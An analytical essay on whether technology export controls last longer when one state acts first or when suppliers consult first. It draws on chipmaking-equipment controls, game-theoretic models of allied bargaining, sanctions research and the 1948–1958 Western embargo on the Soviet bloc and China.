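# Acting First or Consulting First: What Makes Technology Export Controls Last

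## What a technology control regime is, and what it means for one to last

An export control is a rule against sending listed goods, software or know-how to certain buyers without a government licence. Many controls cover dual-use items, which have both civilian and military applications, such as sensors, encryption, computer chips and the machines that make chips. The United States has kept such controls in peacetime since the 1940s and has coordinated them with allies since 1949, according to *Export Controls—International Coordination* (Casey 2023), a Congressional Research Service report. States that keep similar controls and consult about them, usually without a treaty, form a control regime.

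Casey gives two reasons for governments to coordinate export controls. A control does little to deny an item to its target if the target can buy it elsewhere, and domestic exporters lose business to competitors who can still sell it. Governments that agree must still choose whether to settle terms with other suppliers before anyone imposes a control, or to have one government impose its own and ask the rest to follow. People have long disputed whether this choice affects how long a control lasts, and the trade in chipmaking machines has revived the dispute.

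### One machine, several governments

ASML, a Dutch company, builds lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon. Suppose a chip factory in China orders a TWINSCAN NXT:1980i, a model that uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. ASML is also the only company that sells the more advanced machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light.

ASML's export staff must check whether the 1980i is on a control list. These lists describe items by technical parameters, and European Union member states share a common one. In 2023, the common list did not cover the advanced chipmaking equipment that the Dutch government wanted to control (Mayer Brown, 2023). EU law lets a member state add its own controls for reasons of public security, and the Dutch government did so with a national rule that took effect on 1 September 2023 for the newer DUV models. A year later, it extended the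 rule to the 1980i and the older 1970i.

ASML must apply for a licence to sell a listed machine, but the sale is not banned. According to the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), officials judge each application for a destination outside the EU case by case. They may care about the buyer and the purpose as much as the machine. *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a survey by the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes list-based controls from two other types. End-user controls restrict sales to particular companies or people, and end-use controls cover unlisted goods when the buyer intends a certain use, such as a weapons programme. The United States has all three types. EU states have no end-user controls and must use sanctions law to target a particular company.

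American law can reach the same sale, because US re-export rules cover items that have left the United States and move on to another country, including as parts inside a foreign product. Whether the rules apply to a foreign product normally depends on how much of its value comes from controlled American parts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, the rulebook of the US Commerce Department agency that runs these controls, sets the threshold at 25 percent for most destinations, including China, and at 10 percent for a few heavily embargoed countries. If a European machine cost 40 million euros and contained 8 million euros' worth of controlled American parts, the share would be 20 percent and the machine could normally go to China without an American licence.

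For certain lithography machines the threshold is zero. Any controlled American content brings the machine under US jurisdiction if it is going to a factory for advanced chips, unless the country that first exports it has put that equipment on its own control list. This is extraterritorial control, in which one state's rule binds foreign firms trading outside its territory. The foreign direct product rule extends this control to goods that contain no American parts but come from American technology or from a plant that American technology made possible.

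The exemption explains why ASML (2024) told investors, when The Hague listed the 1980i in September 2024, that it would now apply for licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one. ASML called this a technical change and expected no effect on its finances. As a condition of the exemption, Washington required the Netherlands to list the machine but not to refuse the sale, so Dutch officials could in principle grant a licence that American officials would have denied.

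Now suppose the licence is refused. The effect depends on whether the Chinese factory can find another seller. Japanese firms also make DUV machines of this type. If Japan had not placed them under control in July 2023, a Japanese supplier could have taken the order, which specialists call backfilling. A state that lets its firms backfill, or declines to impose a control of its own, is free-riding if it enjoys the security that others' restraint brings without contributing to it. For EUV lithography, the factory has no other seller to turn to. This makes EUV a choke point, a step in the supply chain with so few suppliers that a buyer cannot avoid them.

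Gina Raimondo, the US commerce secretary until January 2025, said in remarks quoted by CSIS, "I have to make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff" from Japan, Korea or Europe. Casey adds that a control other countries do not match is less effective but not necessarily useless, since removing one supplier from the market can still raise the price the buyer pays.

### Four regimes and the rule of consensus

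Four regimes exist today to keep suppliers in step.

- The Nuclear Suppliers Group covers nuclear material, reactors and related equipment, along with dual-use items that could serve a weapons programme. With 48 governments, Russia and China among them, it is the largest, according to Reitmann (2025), in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group*.
- The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons and the materials for making them.
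- The Missile Technology Control Regime covers missiles and the technology behind them.
- The Wassenaar Arrangement covers conventional arms and dual-use goods, and it is the natural home for chipmaking tools. It replaced the Cold War committee known as CoCom, and its 42 members include both Russia and Ukraine.

None of the four regimes can order a member to do anything. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that their lists and guidelines bind members politically but not legally, and that members take every decision by consensus. This makes joining easy, because no government is committed to a control it opposes, but it also makes the lists hard to change. According to CSIS, the chance to add an item to the Wassenaar list typically comes once a year, and an addition can take up to three years even in good conditions. CSIS considers agreement on anything geopolitically significant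 unfeasible with Russia as a member. The Wassenaar Arrangement also describes itself as not directed against any state, which is hard to reconcile with a control aimed at China.

Members still update the lists continuously, according to SIPRI. Technical revisions probably pass, while an entry that one member sees as harmful to itself or a partner does not. Under the same rule, one objection can prevent a deletion, so an entry may stay on a list after support for it has faded.

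### Acting first, consulting first, acting under a deadline

A state acts first when it imposes controls before other suppliers have agreed to match them. The United States did this in October 2022, when it restricted exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Japan and the Netherlands reportedly agreed to similar restrictions a few months later.

Suppliers that consult first agree on controls before any of them acts. The measures against Russia in February 2022 come close to this. By the time of the White House announcement, which Casey cites, the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had already told Washington they planned parallel action. In all, 37 countries joined the United States in committing to substantially similar controls.

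A state acts under a deadline when it gives other states a fixed time to match its controls and says that it will otherwise restrict their exports itself. An example is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, a bill introduced on 2 April 2026. It would start talks at once with allies that make chip tools and give them 150 days to adopt controls like the American ones. After that, US agencies would have to assert jurisdiction over the exports of any ally that had not complied, though they could lift the measures if it later did. In late November 2026, when the bill was still not law, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to", as Quell (2026) reported in *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*.

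Some cases are hard to classify. A government may act first in order to bring hesitant suppliers along, a motive that Casey lists among the uses of export controls. The zero threshold for lithography machines gives allies a similar inducement, with no deadline, since an ally can end the American claim by putting the machine on its own control list. The workable test is what the other suppliers had agreed to on the day the first control took effect. By that test, the October 2022 rules count as acting first, whatever came of them later.

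### Five questions about durability

Durability is how well a control holds over time. A durable control doesn't always succeed, since it can stay in force for decades while its target finds the technology elsewhere. Durability is mostly a matter of whether the control survives, whether members stay, update the list, and enforce it against their own firms, and whether the state that started it, the initiator, keeps to it. The think tank CNAS (2020) applied a related standard, writing that allies must agree on an effective control and then all enforce and update it.

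Survival is the easiest sense of lasting to observe and the least informative. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) states in its history that it "was not active" between 1978 and 1991, although its guidelines remained in place. The regime survived those thirteen years but was hardly updated. The consequences became apparent in the early 1990s, when evidence emerged that Iraq had been acquiring dual-use items that the guidelines did not cover and using them to build equipment that they did cover. Members added a dual-use list in 1992. Survival is also ambiguous, because a regime's controls can outlast its forum. When CoCom's members dissolved it in 1994, they agreed to keep applying its lists at home until a successor was ready.

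The Wassenaar Arrangement has kept all 33 founding states and added nine more. But in October 2023, a year after Washington imposed its controls on chipmaking equipment, the United States was still waiting for Wassenaar to adopt them. Washington revised its own controls in October 2023, December 2024 and January 2025, faster than any consensus body could. Its allies moved more slowly, and as of early 2025 CSIS found none that had publicly put end-user controls on Chinese AI and chip companies as the United States had.

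Enforcement is harder to judge from outside because every regime leaves it to national authorities. Each Wassenaar member decides for itself whether to approve or deny a transfer, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group takes no collective decisions on licence applications. Two governments with identical control lists can therefore reach different decisions on the same machine. Enforcement depends on whether a government is willing to prosecute companies that employ its own voters or deny them licences, and that willingness cannot be judged from its membership in a regime.

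The initiator's constancy deserves a separate question because the initiator has usually asked others to give up sales for its sake. If it later relaxes its own rule, they have reason to feel cheated and to relax theirs. Casey finds that American export control statutes since 1949 stressed control in some periods and urged decontrol in others. The MATCH Act would demand more constancy from allies than from the United States. If an ally weakened its controls, US agencies would have to reimpose the American ones within 60 days, but the act itself would expire after five years.

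### Why a count of successes misleads

Counting how many controls lasted after governments acted first or consulted first would not by itself show which approach works better, because governments do not choose the order at random. They often act alone because talks look slow or hopeless, and the conditions that make talks hopeless also make a control hard to sustain.

The American chip rules are an example of a government acting first because prior agreement looked out of reach. Many of the companies and trade bodies that commented on the October 2022 controls objected that Washington should have secured the agreement of other suppliers beforehand. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), officials replied that urgent security concerns "dictate control pending adoption through the Wassenaar Arrangement". Adoption was unlikely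 to come soon, because the Arrangement works by consensus and Russia is a member. CNAS had argued in 2020 that difficulty in reaching quick agreement does not by itself justify acting alone.

An invented example shows the distortion. In ten easy cases, suppliers broadly share a fear of the target, and in ten hard ones they do not. Controls last in eight of the easy cases and three of the hard ones, whether governments consult first or act first. If governments consult first in the easy cases and act first in the hard ones, a simple count gives a success rate of 80 percent for consulting first and 30 percent for acting first, although the order made no difference.

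The bias can also favour unilateral controls. American law has tended to steer them toward items that buyers cannot easily get elsewhere, where acting alone is most likely to work. The U.S. Code now describes multilateral controls as the most effective kind and calls for limits on unilateral ones, which it rates as generally less effective for items widely available abroad. An earlier law was stricter. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), a 1988 amendment barred unilateral national security controls except on items with no foreign availability. To the extent that officials obeyed, the unilateral controls of those years are a sample that favours acting alone. Talks that collapse without producing a control are not counted, which makes consulting first look more successful than it is, because its worst failures are left out.

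Useful comparisons therefore keep the circumstances as similar as history allows, by looking at the same technology under two approaches, or at two controls with a similar number of suppliers and degree of shared alarm. It also helps to know how likely the initiator thought agreement was when it acted. If a government imposed a control alone after years of fruitless talks, and half the other suppliers later matched it, that may be stronger evidence for acting first than a dozen agreements among states that already wanted the same thing are for consulting.

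## Why the order of moves should matter: incentives and the record of sanctions

A government deciding whether to match another country's export control weighs the sales its firms would lose against the security it would gain. The order of moves changes what it gets by refusing. If the leading country has already stopped selling, an ally that refuses keeps its own customers and can take over the leader's, whereas refusing while the leader is still selling leaves trade as it was.

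### The price of an ally's agreement

Four quantities describe the ally's choice. Let π be the yearly profit that its firms now make from the target, and b the extra profit they could make by backfilling. Let s be the value the ally puts on the security it gains by joining. Let p be whatever the leader adds to make joining more attractive than staying out, such as a payment, a trade concession or the threat of a penalty.

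Suppose the leader acts first. If the ally joins, its firms give up π and it receives s + p. If it stays out, it keeps π and adds b. It joins when

s + p > π + b.

Suppose instead that the leader makes a conditional offer, promising to restrict its exports only if the ally does the same. Staying out now brings the ally π and nothing more, because the leader goes on selling and leaves no orders to take over. It joins when

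s + p > π.

If π = 10, b = 6 and s = 4, an ally deciding after the leader has moved first compares 4 + p from joining with 16 from staying out, so p must exceed 12. Under a conditional offer, it compares 4 + p with 10, so p must exceed 6. Moving first therefore doubles what the leader must offer for the same agreement. The difference equals b, the business the leader gave up and the ally could take.

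A penalty can replace a payment. A leader whose extraterritorial controls can block foreign sales can reduce what the ally earns by staying out. Blocking three quarters of the 16 would leave the ally with 4, the same as its security gain, and blocking any more would bring it in without compensation.

The threshold that p must pass is in effect the ally's price, and it changes with the circumstances:

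| Circumstances | Price after a first move | Price under a conditional offer |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case (π = 10, b = 6, s = 4) | 12 | 6 |
| The first move convinces the ally of the danger (s rises to 10) | 6 | 6 |
| Choke point (b = 0) | 6 | 6 |
| The target needs both suppliers' goods together (b = −3) | 3 | 6 |
| The target stockpiles during talks (s falls to 2) | 12 | 8 |

The conditional offer has a weakness that the table leaves out. It works only if the ally believes that the leader would keep selling if the ally refused. If the leader thinks the technology is so dangerous that it would restrict exports even alone, the ally can work this out, refuse, and wait for the leader to act, which brings the price back to 12. A government's alarm therefore weakens its bargaining position, and officials who have called a sale a grave threat to national security cannot easily threaten to continue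 it.

### Why others may do less when one does more

Security from a joint control is close to what economists call a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they helped provide it. Varian's *Sequential Provision of Public Goods* (1990), an early version of a model he published in 1994, studies two parties who divide their wealth between private consumption and such a good. Each cares about the total supplied, not who supplied it, and knows the other's preferences. Each unit the first mover supplies reduces the follower's contribution by one, until the follower gives nothing. If the follower would have supplied 6 units alone, it adds 2 when the first mover has supplied 4 and nothing when the first mover has supplied 6.

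Varian's main result is that the total contributed is never larger when one party moves first than when both decide at once, because the first mover can commit itself to giving little and leave the rest to the other. The total may be smaller if the party that values the good most goes first. In one of Varian's examples, a party that would supply 1 unit on its own supplies nothing if it moves first and expects the other to supply more than about 0.37. The total can then fall from 1 unit to just over 0.37.

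Governments that act first on export controls usually do the opposite of this, restricting a great deal and hoping that others will follow. Varian's result on totals therefore doesn't imply that their controls will fail. Only the follower's response carries over, and even that depends on his assumption that one party's contribution is a perfect substitute for the other's. Where two firms sell competing machines, neither government's restrictions can replace the other's, because the target buys from whichever firm still sells. In that case, the follower holds back from imposing controls because of the lost profit in the inequalities above.

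Varian also found that each party would gain by subsidising the other's contribution. When their preferences are identical, even a tiny subsidy makes the recipient supply the whole amount, because contributing now costs the recipient slightly less than it costs the other party. If both parties name their subsidy rates before either contributes, the total contribution is efficient. This supports settling p early, while both suppliers are still free to choose.

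In experiments, people behave roughly as Varian predicted but less selfishly. Gächter and colleagues (2009), in *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods*, tested his two-person setting and found that people contributed less when they gave in turn than when they gave at the same time. But some second movers punished a low first contribution by giving less than was in their own interest, which led first movers to give more than they otherwise would have. In Nosenzo and Sefton's (2010) experiment, participants who could influence the timing avoided the order that does the most harm in Varian's model and tended to put off contributing. Waiting did them little harm, but it can matter more with export controls, because the target may be stockpiling in the meantime.

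Climate economists have studied a similar problem. Hoel (1991), in *Global environmental problems*, considered two countries that both gain from lower emissions, one of which cuts more than its material interest warrants. The other country then has less to gain from cutting, so it cuts less, and total emissions fall by less than the first country's extra cut. According to Brandt (2003), in *Unilateral actions*, Hoel also found that a unilateral cut could raise total emissions. This can happen when the countries later bargain, because a country that has already committed to a cut has less to offer in exchange for cuts by the other.

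Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, reached a related conclusion for countries that do not know each other's costs. When a country commits to large emissions cuts before negotiating, it leaves smaller gains to negotiate over, which makes an efficient agreement less likely. The same reasoning applies well to export controls, because a leader that has already given up its sales can no longer offer to do so unless its allies believe it might resume them.

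Hoel took the first country's extra concern as given, and his pessimism depends on his assumption that the other country learned nothing from it. A conditional offer avoids his problem because each side's restraint depends on the other's. *Focusing climate negotiations on a uniform common commitment can promote cooperation* provides some experimental support for negotiating that way. It found only limited success for individual commitments and better prospects for one uniform commitment, such as a minimum carbon price.

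### When a first move changes minds

An ally may put its security gain at 4 because it doubts the leader's account of the danger. If the leader then gives up valuable sales, the ally may conclude that no government would do so without good reason. In the table, the ally raises its estimate to 10, and its price after a first move drops from 12 to 6. An unconvinced ally would ask the same price under a conditional offer. Acting first gives the leader an advantage only if it raises the ally's estimate of its security gain by more than it raises the profit from backfilling. In this example both rise by 6, so the leader gains no advantage.

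*Toward an Economic Theory of Leadership* (Hermalin, 1998) offers a reason why an ally might believe a sacrifice more readily than a briefing. *Leadership and Economic Theory* (Wallis, Dollery and Ho, 2002) describes its model, in which a team's output is its members' total effort multiplied by a productivity factor, and each member receives a share of the output. Only the leader learns the factor before work begins. She wants the others to work hard whatever the factor is, so they ignore what she tells them. But they can see how hard she works, and they believe the factor is high only if she works harder than she would have if everyone had known it. When she does, they work harder too. The team ends up better off than if everyone had known the factor from the start, because members who receive only a fraction of the return on their effort otherwise work too little.

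This logic applies to an export control only if the leader knows more than its allies and the control requires a sacrifice that an unworried government would not make. Allies learn very little from a rule that mostly affects products the leader's firms no longer sell, or that places the cost on foreign firms. The danger must also be shared, as the productivity factor is in Hermalin's team. If the target threatens the leader far more than the ally, the leader's sacrifice shows only that the leader is worried.

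Brandt applied the same idea to Hoel's climate setting. He assumed that the costs of cutting emissions are the same everywhere, that a country can pay to learn what they are, and that it cannot prove to others what it has learned. A country that discovers low costs then gains by cutting first, because the others infer that cutting is cheap for them too. The gain is less likely when countries' costs are less closely linked, or when the country learns its costs only imperfectly. Brandt (2013) later used similar reasoning for the damage a country suffers, where early cuts can credibly show that the damage is high.

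Brandt also described a curse on the first mover. When several countries are thinking of moving, each guesses how the others will respond, and the one with the most optimistic guess moves first. That guess is probably too optimistic. A government planning controls on its own could make the same mistake if it acts because its officials are unusually confident that allies will follow.

This argument depends heavily on the assumption that nobody can verify private information. Close allies share intelligence and can check at least part of what the leader claims. To the extent that they can, talks raise s as effectively as a sacrifice does, without creating an opportunity for backfilling. In the worked example, if s is 10 and the leader is still selling, the ally would join without payment. Wallis and colleagues raised a more general objection, that a leader's words cannot persuade anyone in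 Hermalin's model, although in practice rhetoric often does.

*Leadership in Teams*, an experiment on Hermalin's model, found that leading by example worked more through reciprocity than through signalling. Followers mostly responded to the leader's effort with effort of their own and were less concerned with what it revealed. If allied governments behave like this, a leader's restraint can win partners even when they learn nothing new from it.

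### Choke points and stockpiles

At a choke point, the ally cannot supply what the leader has stopped selling, so b is zero and the two prices are equal. Consulting first then does not lower the price, and the leader may as well act at once. The ally still won't join for free, because it would lose its own sales. In the example, it needs more than 6.

Some goods are useful only together. Suppose a factory needs the leader's machine for one production step and the ally's machine for the next. When the leader stops selling, the factory cannot expand, so it also buys less from the ally. If the ally loses 3 this way, b is −3, and the price after a first move falls to 3, half the price under a conditional offer. Acting first is therefore most promising when the leader sells something the ally's customers cannot do without, and least promising when the leader's firms and the ally's compete for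 the same orders.

Stockpiling is a reason not to consult first. Talks take time, and a target that hears of them can buy ahead. If a chip factory needs 20 machines a year and buys 60 during a year of negotiations, it has two years of spare supply when the control starts. The control denies it nothing until that stock runs out. In the table, this halves the ally's security gain and raises its price under a conditional offer from 6 to 8. Even if the stockpile wiped out the gain, the price would reach only 10, less than the 12 the leader would face after a first move. Stockpiling can raise the ally's price above what it would be after a first move only if s is larger than b.

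The greater risk for the leader is making concessions for an agreement that no longer achieves much. The ally's firms profit from the rush of orders before controls begin, so they have an interest in slow talks. A leader that expects this may reasonably act first, knowing that it will have to offer allies more afterwards. Concern about delay was part of the American case for moving first in 2022.

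### A temptation that returns every year

Because π and b are yearly amounts, a single payment is not enough. If the leader acts first and pays the ally 13 once, the ally joins for a year. The next year, the ally can again earn 16 by selling, compared with a security gain of only 4 from staying in. To keep the ally in, the leader must pay more than 12 every year or maintain a penalty of the same size.

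A conditional offer has a cheaper means of enforcement, since the leader can start selling again if the ally cheats. Suppose the ally has joined for p = 7 and so receives 11 a year. If it breaks the agreement while the leader still holds back, it earns 16 for a year. The leader then finds out and resumes its own sales, and the ally's profit goes back to 10. Let δ be the weight that the ally's government gives to next year's returns compared with this year's. Keeping the agreement is at least as good as breaking it when

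11 ≥ 16(1 − δ) + 10δ,

which means that δ must be at least 5/6, or about 0.83. If the leader needs two years to notice, the ally earns 16 twice and δ must be at least about 0.91. A payment of 7 was enough to get the ally's signature, but a government that expects to lose office soon, or one that thinks cheating will go unnoticed, will not keep to the agreement at that price. The leader can raise the payment or improve its monitoring.

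In *Instrumental or Symbolic?*, Walentek models sanctions partners as players in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Cooperation can last if the probability that the two will meet again is at least the cost of cooperating divided by its benefit. With a cost of 6 and a benefit of 10, that probability must be at least 0.6. In larger groups, where a state often deals with partners it has not met before, the probability that a partner knows its past conduct must meet the same threshold. Regular meetings in a shared organisation make both conditions easier to satisfy.

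The American grain embargo against the Soviet Union shows how quickly exporters can abandon a promise to limit sales when breaking it is profitable. *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions* (Drezner, 2000) recounts that President Carter announced the embargo after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Eight days later Canada, the European Community, Australia and Argentina pledged to limit their own sales and not to exploit the embargo. Within days Soviet buyers offered Argentina 25 percent above the market price, and its agriculture minister said the country would not take part. In April 1980 Argentina signed a five-year supply agreement. Australia and then Canada increased their sales, and the Soviet Union imported a record 31 million tonnes that year. President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after taking office.

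All the exporters opposed the invasion, and the pledges came almost at once, but Washington had no way to make up for b, which the Soviet premium had increased. Drezner draws on the political scientist Lisa Martin to explain why one departure led to others. Each state gains more from a sanction when many others take part, so coalitions can form quickly on weak support and fall apart just as quickly. In the terms used here, s depends on how many suppliers have joined. Threats to punish a country that leaves are rarely credible, Drezner adds, because once it has gone the others have little to gain from a second quarrel.

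### What the sanctions data measure

Statistical studies of economic sanctions are the largest body of evidence on whether partners help, but they do not directly test whether the order of moves matters. They record how many states took part, or how fully, but not whether the partners had agreed before the first measure took effect. They also measure success by the concessions the target made, although an export control can restrict a target's access to technology for decades without winning any concession, or break down soon after winning one. None of these studies measures whether members updated a control or enforced it against their own firms.

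Gary Hufbauer, Jeffrey Schott and Kimberly Elliott compiled a record of sanctions since 1914. The data did not support the assumption, held by most scholars until the 1980s, that sanctions without partners were close to futile. At least four studies concluded that the successful cases had the least cooperation among the states imposing them. According to Drezner, no statistical test had found a significant positive link between cooperation and success.

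Drezner tried to explain this using 110 episodes from the same record, which runs to 1990. On the record's four-step scale of cooperation, 61 episodes had none and only ten had significant cooperation. He found no support for the idea that coalitions fail because they form over the hardest disputes, or because partners who rally around a principle cannot then compromise with the target. Cooperation was not significantly related to territorial disputes or prior hostility, and appeals to sovereignty did not make sanctions last longer.

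His third explanation, weak enforcement, fit the evidence better. When no international organisation backed the coalition, more cooperation went with significantly smaller concessions, and each step up the cooperation scale lowered the estimated concession score by 0.59. With an organisation's backing, each step raised the score by 0.32. Drezner concluded that a target facing an informal coalition waits for it to break up. An organisation can reassure each member that the others will hold firm, compensate those who waver, and help governments answer objections from exporters at home.

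The estimates are less favourable to organisations than this summary suggests. The regression also subtracts 1.40 for organisational support, although this estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that a coalition with an organisation's backing scores slightly worse than a state acting alone if cooperation is minor, and better only if cooperation is at least modest. Organisations backed just 24 of the episodes, so these comparisons are based on few cases.

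The regression also understates the value of coalitions in general, because it compares episodes in which the target bore equal costs, and raising those costs is the main thing a broad coalition can do. Drezner estimated separately that each step of cooperation raised the target's costs by about 0.74 percent of national income, and that each further percent raised the concession score by about 0.21. This effect offsets only a quarter of the penalty for informal cooperation, so his conclusion survives. The same cost figures led him to distinguish smuggling by firms from open withdrawal by governments. Targets' costs rose when more states joined, which suggests that governments changing course did more harm to sanctions than smuggling did.

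Bapat and Morgan (2009) reversed the earlier average with newer data, finding that multilateral sanctions worked more often than unilateral ones. They used the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, which covers 888 cases from 1971 to 2000 and includes sanctions that governments threatened but never imposed. Walentek reports that an update to 1,412 cases gave the same result. Threats matter because a target that expects to suffer may give way before the sanctions begin, so a study of imposed sanctions alone would miss the most effective ones. Bapat and Morgan also found that coalitions did well with a single issue at stake but needed an international institution to hold them together when there were several.

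Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, then tested how far such findings depend on the choice of statistical model. They took eighteen factors from earlier research and ran a regression on every possible combination, 262,143 in total. Only two factors were robustly linked to success at both the threat and imposition stages: severe costs to the target and the involvement of an international institution. Having more than one sender, which they recorded only as yes or no, was not one of them. The average advantage of coalitions thus depends on the data and the model, while evidence in favor of institutions appears in both datasets.

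Drezner counted an episode as having institutional backing if an organisation called for sanctions or enforced them, even if one state had already begun. His measure therefore doesn't show that states consulted first, even though organisations usually debate before their members act. Scholars also disagree about whether an organisation's support comes before states decide to cooperate. In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Martin assumed that it does. Drezner argued that the leading state lobbies governments and their representatives in the organisation together, so neither the support nor the cooperation clearly comes first.

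Martin's own study, which Walentek summarises, comes closer to the ally's choice because it is about whether other states join, not whether the target gives in. Martin distinguished three routes to cooperation, which correspond to different values in the worked example. States may already share an interest, so that s exceeds π + b without any inducement. They may face a prisoner's dilemma that an institution can help them solve. Or a powerful state may coerce the rest with a large p. Across 99 cases, she found that institutions played a crucial part and that cooperation was greater when the leading state bore higher costs. The finding on costs agrees with Hermalin's argument that sacrifice convinces people, but it could also arise because a state that bears high costs has more reason to press others to share them.

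Walentek more recently tested why states join sanctions, using the larger dataset. He found that a state's record of observing earlier multilateral sanctions and its years in the organisation coordinating them both predicted multilateral sanctions. This supports the repeated-game account over the view that governments seek partners mainly to please voters. It also suggests that relationships built before a dispute matter as much as the order of announcements during it.

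Of these studies, Drezner's analysis of how long sanctions lasted comes closest to addressing durability. Sanctions lasted about five years on average, and 70 percent ended sooner. Neither the extent of cooperation nor the support of an organisation had a discernible effect on duration. But an episode can be short because the target gave in or because the coalition fell apart, and his regression treats the two alike.

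## The embargo on the Soviet bloc and China, 1948–1958

The Western embargo on the Soviet bloc began with the United States acting alone. In December 1947 its National Security Council, which advises the president on foreign and defence policy, decided to restrict exports to the bloc of goods that were scarce in America or would add to the bloc's military strength. The Commerce Department began licensing exports to Europe on 1 March 1948, before the other suppliers had agreed to any controls. According to the department's secret staff study *The Consultative Group* (1955), the cabinet did not decide to seek similar controls from Western Europe and Canada until 26 March, and the government did not order its negotiators to open talks until late August. The common embargo of 1950 resulted from about twenty months of negotiation.

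American officials sorted the goods into two lists. List 1A held items that were mostly of direct military use, and the United States refused to sell most of them to Eastern Europe. List 1B held capital goods with many uses, which it sold in limited quantities, as the US State Department (1949) explained to its consul in Beijing. By early 1950, List 1A had 167 items and List 1B had about 300, according to *Trade as a strategic weapon* (Mastanduno, 1988).

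### Twenty months of bargaining

These controls cost the United States little, because the bloc had never accounted for a significant share of American trade. But some West European countries depended on the bloc for grain, timber and coal, and sold it goods in return. American officials accepted that some of this trade had to continue. Mastanduno notes that they estimated Western Europe would need to import $5–6 billion of goods from the East during the Marshall Plan, the American aid programme for European recovery.

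The agency that ran the Marshall Plan also negotiated the controls. In January 1949 the deputy chief of its London mission, Siegbert (1949), reported that Britain had drawn up its own list, covering 101 of the 161 items then on 1A. The British would not put it into force until they had consulted other Europeans. On 17 January they met French, Italian, Dutch, Belgian, Swedish and Swiss representatives in Paris without the Americans, partly because the British and French thought the others would speak more freely. Some governments were ready to agree on lists with Washington. Others wanted to receive the American list as information, without committing to anything.

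The British gave Siegbert three reasons for waiting. Consultation might produce more uniform lists. If Britain published its shorter list, other governments would have no reason to offer the Americans more. And if Britain applied controls before the others did, it might lose ground in trade negotiations with the East. Siegbert thought a delay of up to four weeks might help, but a longer one would encourage governments to stall. Britain had been licensing the 1A goods since April and by July was generally keeping them out of Eastern Europe, as the British minister Noel-Baker (1949) told the Australian government in *Control of Exports of Strategic Materials to Communist China*.

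Britain and France meanwhile produced a joint list much shorter than the American ones, and bilateral talks continued until mid-1949. In October, the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands and Belgium met in Paris and formed the Consultative Group. In January 1950 the group agreed to set up a permanent Coordinating Committee, CoCom, which first met in February. The group approved its lists in May.

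### A committee without powers

Ministers or heads of delegation met from time to time in the Consultative Group to set policy, and CoCom did the detailed work in Paris. CoCom kept three main lists. Members embargoed the goods on one, sold those on another in limited quantities, and monitored exports of those on the surveillance list. Any member could apply stricter controls of its own.

Any member could block a CoCom decision, and CoCom could not make members enforce the controls it adopted. Each government licensed its own firms' exports. The arrangement never became a treaty because several governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc (Lind and Mastanduno 2025, *Hard Then, Harder Now*). The British government was already reticent in March 1949, when a minister told the Commons that no American memorandum urging limits on Eastern trade had arrived (Hansard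 1949). British officials had already been working through the American list two months earlier.

American diplomats learned to work around the unanimity rule. They lobbied governments one at a time, sometimes at the highest level, and tried to leave any lone objector facing the combined opinion of the rest. The Commerce Department's staff reported that this worked in a number of cases but not always. They still considered the rule indispensable, because no government would have joined without a veto. In June 1951, Washington planned to sound out Britain and France before proposing tighter lists to the whole group. US State Department (1951) files show that the American delegation understood it would not press its original proposals unless both fully agreed.

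The committee also relied heavily on the United States, which had started it, submitted most of the proposals for new controls, and supplied much of the intelligence and technical support. Most other governments kept no comparable delegation in Paris and spoke up mainly when their own trade was at stake.

### War in Korea and the threat to aid

Even after the Korean War began in June 1950, agreement in Paris did not guarantee that governments would act. In July the US State Department (1950), which had assumed that British controls on exports to China were already in force, cabled London that it was "astonished" to learn they were not.

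The war nevertheless made Western Europe fear a Soviet attack far more than before. According to Mastanduno, this fear made the allies willing to accept economic warfare, meaning controls intended to weaken the target's whole economy and not just its armed forces. By early 1954 the common lists held 474 items. The United States controlled another 113 on its own, so the allies had accepted about four-fifths of the American total. Five years earlier, Britain had been willing to control less than two-thirds of list 1A alone.

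The allies also depended on American aid, and Congress tried to use that dependence. In May 1951 the Senate voted unanimously to end economic aid to any country that sold the bloc war materials, or goods that the defence secretary thought useful for making them. The US State Department (1951) called the vote a "surprise move". President Truman signed the measure because it was attached to urgently needed spending, but he called it "seriously defective" and asked for a better law, according to the Truman Library (1951). In October Congress replaced it with the *Mutual Defense Assistance Control Act of 1951*, usually called the Battle Act after its sponsor, Representative Laurie Battle. The Senate passed the act by 55 votes to 16, according to the US State Department's historians.

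The act required the president to end all military, economic and financial aid to a country that knowingly allowed a listed shipment to the bloc. He had no discretion if the shipment contained arms or atomic materials, but for other goods he could continue aid if ending it would "clearly be detrimental to the security of the United States".

Cases came up soon after the act's lists took effect in January 1952. Three letters in the Truman Library (1952) concern Dutch oil-drilling equipment that had gone to Poland, an Italian grinding machine for Romania, and a 13,000-ton tanker that a Danish firm had delivered to the Soviet Union. Aid continued each time. That December, Truman again kept aid going after Britain, France and Italy shipped $2.5 million worth of embargoed goods (Truman Library, 1952). He told Congress that all these shipments fulfilled contracts that predated the lists. His successor,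 Eisenhower, made the same choice when five allies shipped about $6 million worth of goods, Time reported.

### Coercion or persuasion

Mastanduno disputes accounts in which Washington forced the embargo on its allies by threatening their aid. Commerce and defence officials suggested coercion in April 1950, in case talks at the highest level failed, but the State Department opposed it and its position became policy. He argues that the allies then widened the lists because the Korean War had frightened them and because American officials bargained patiently.

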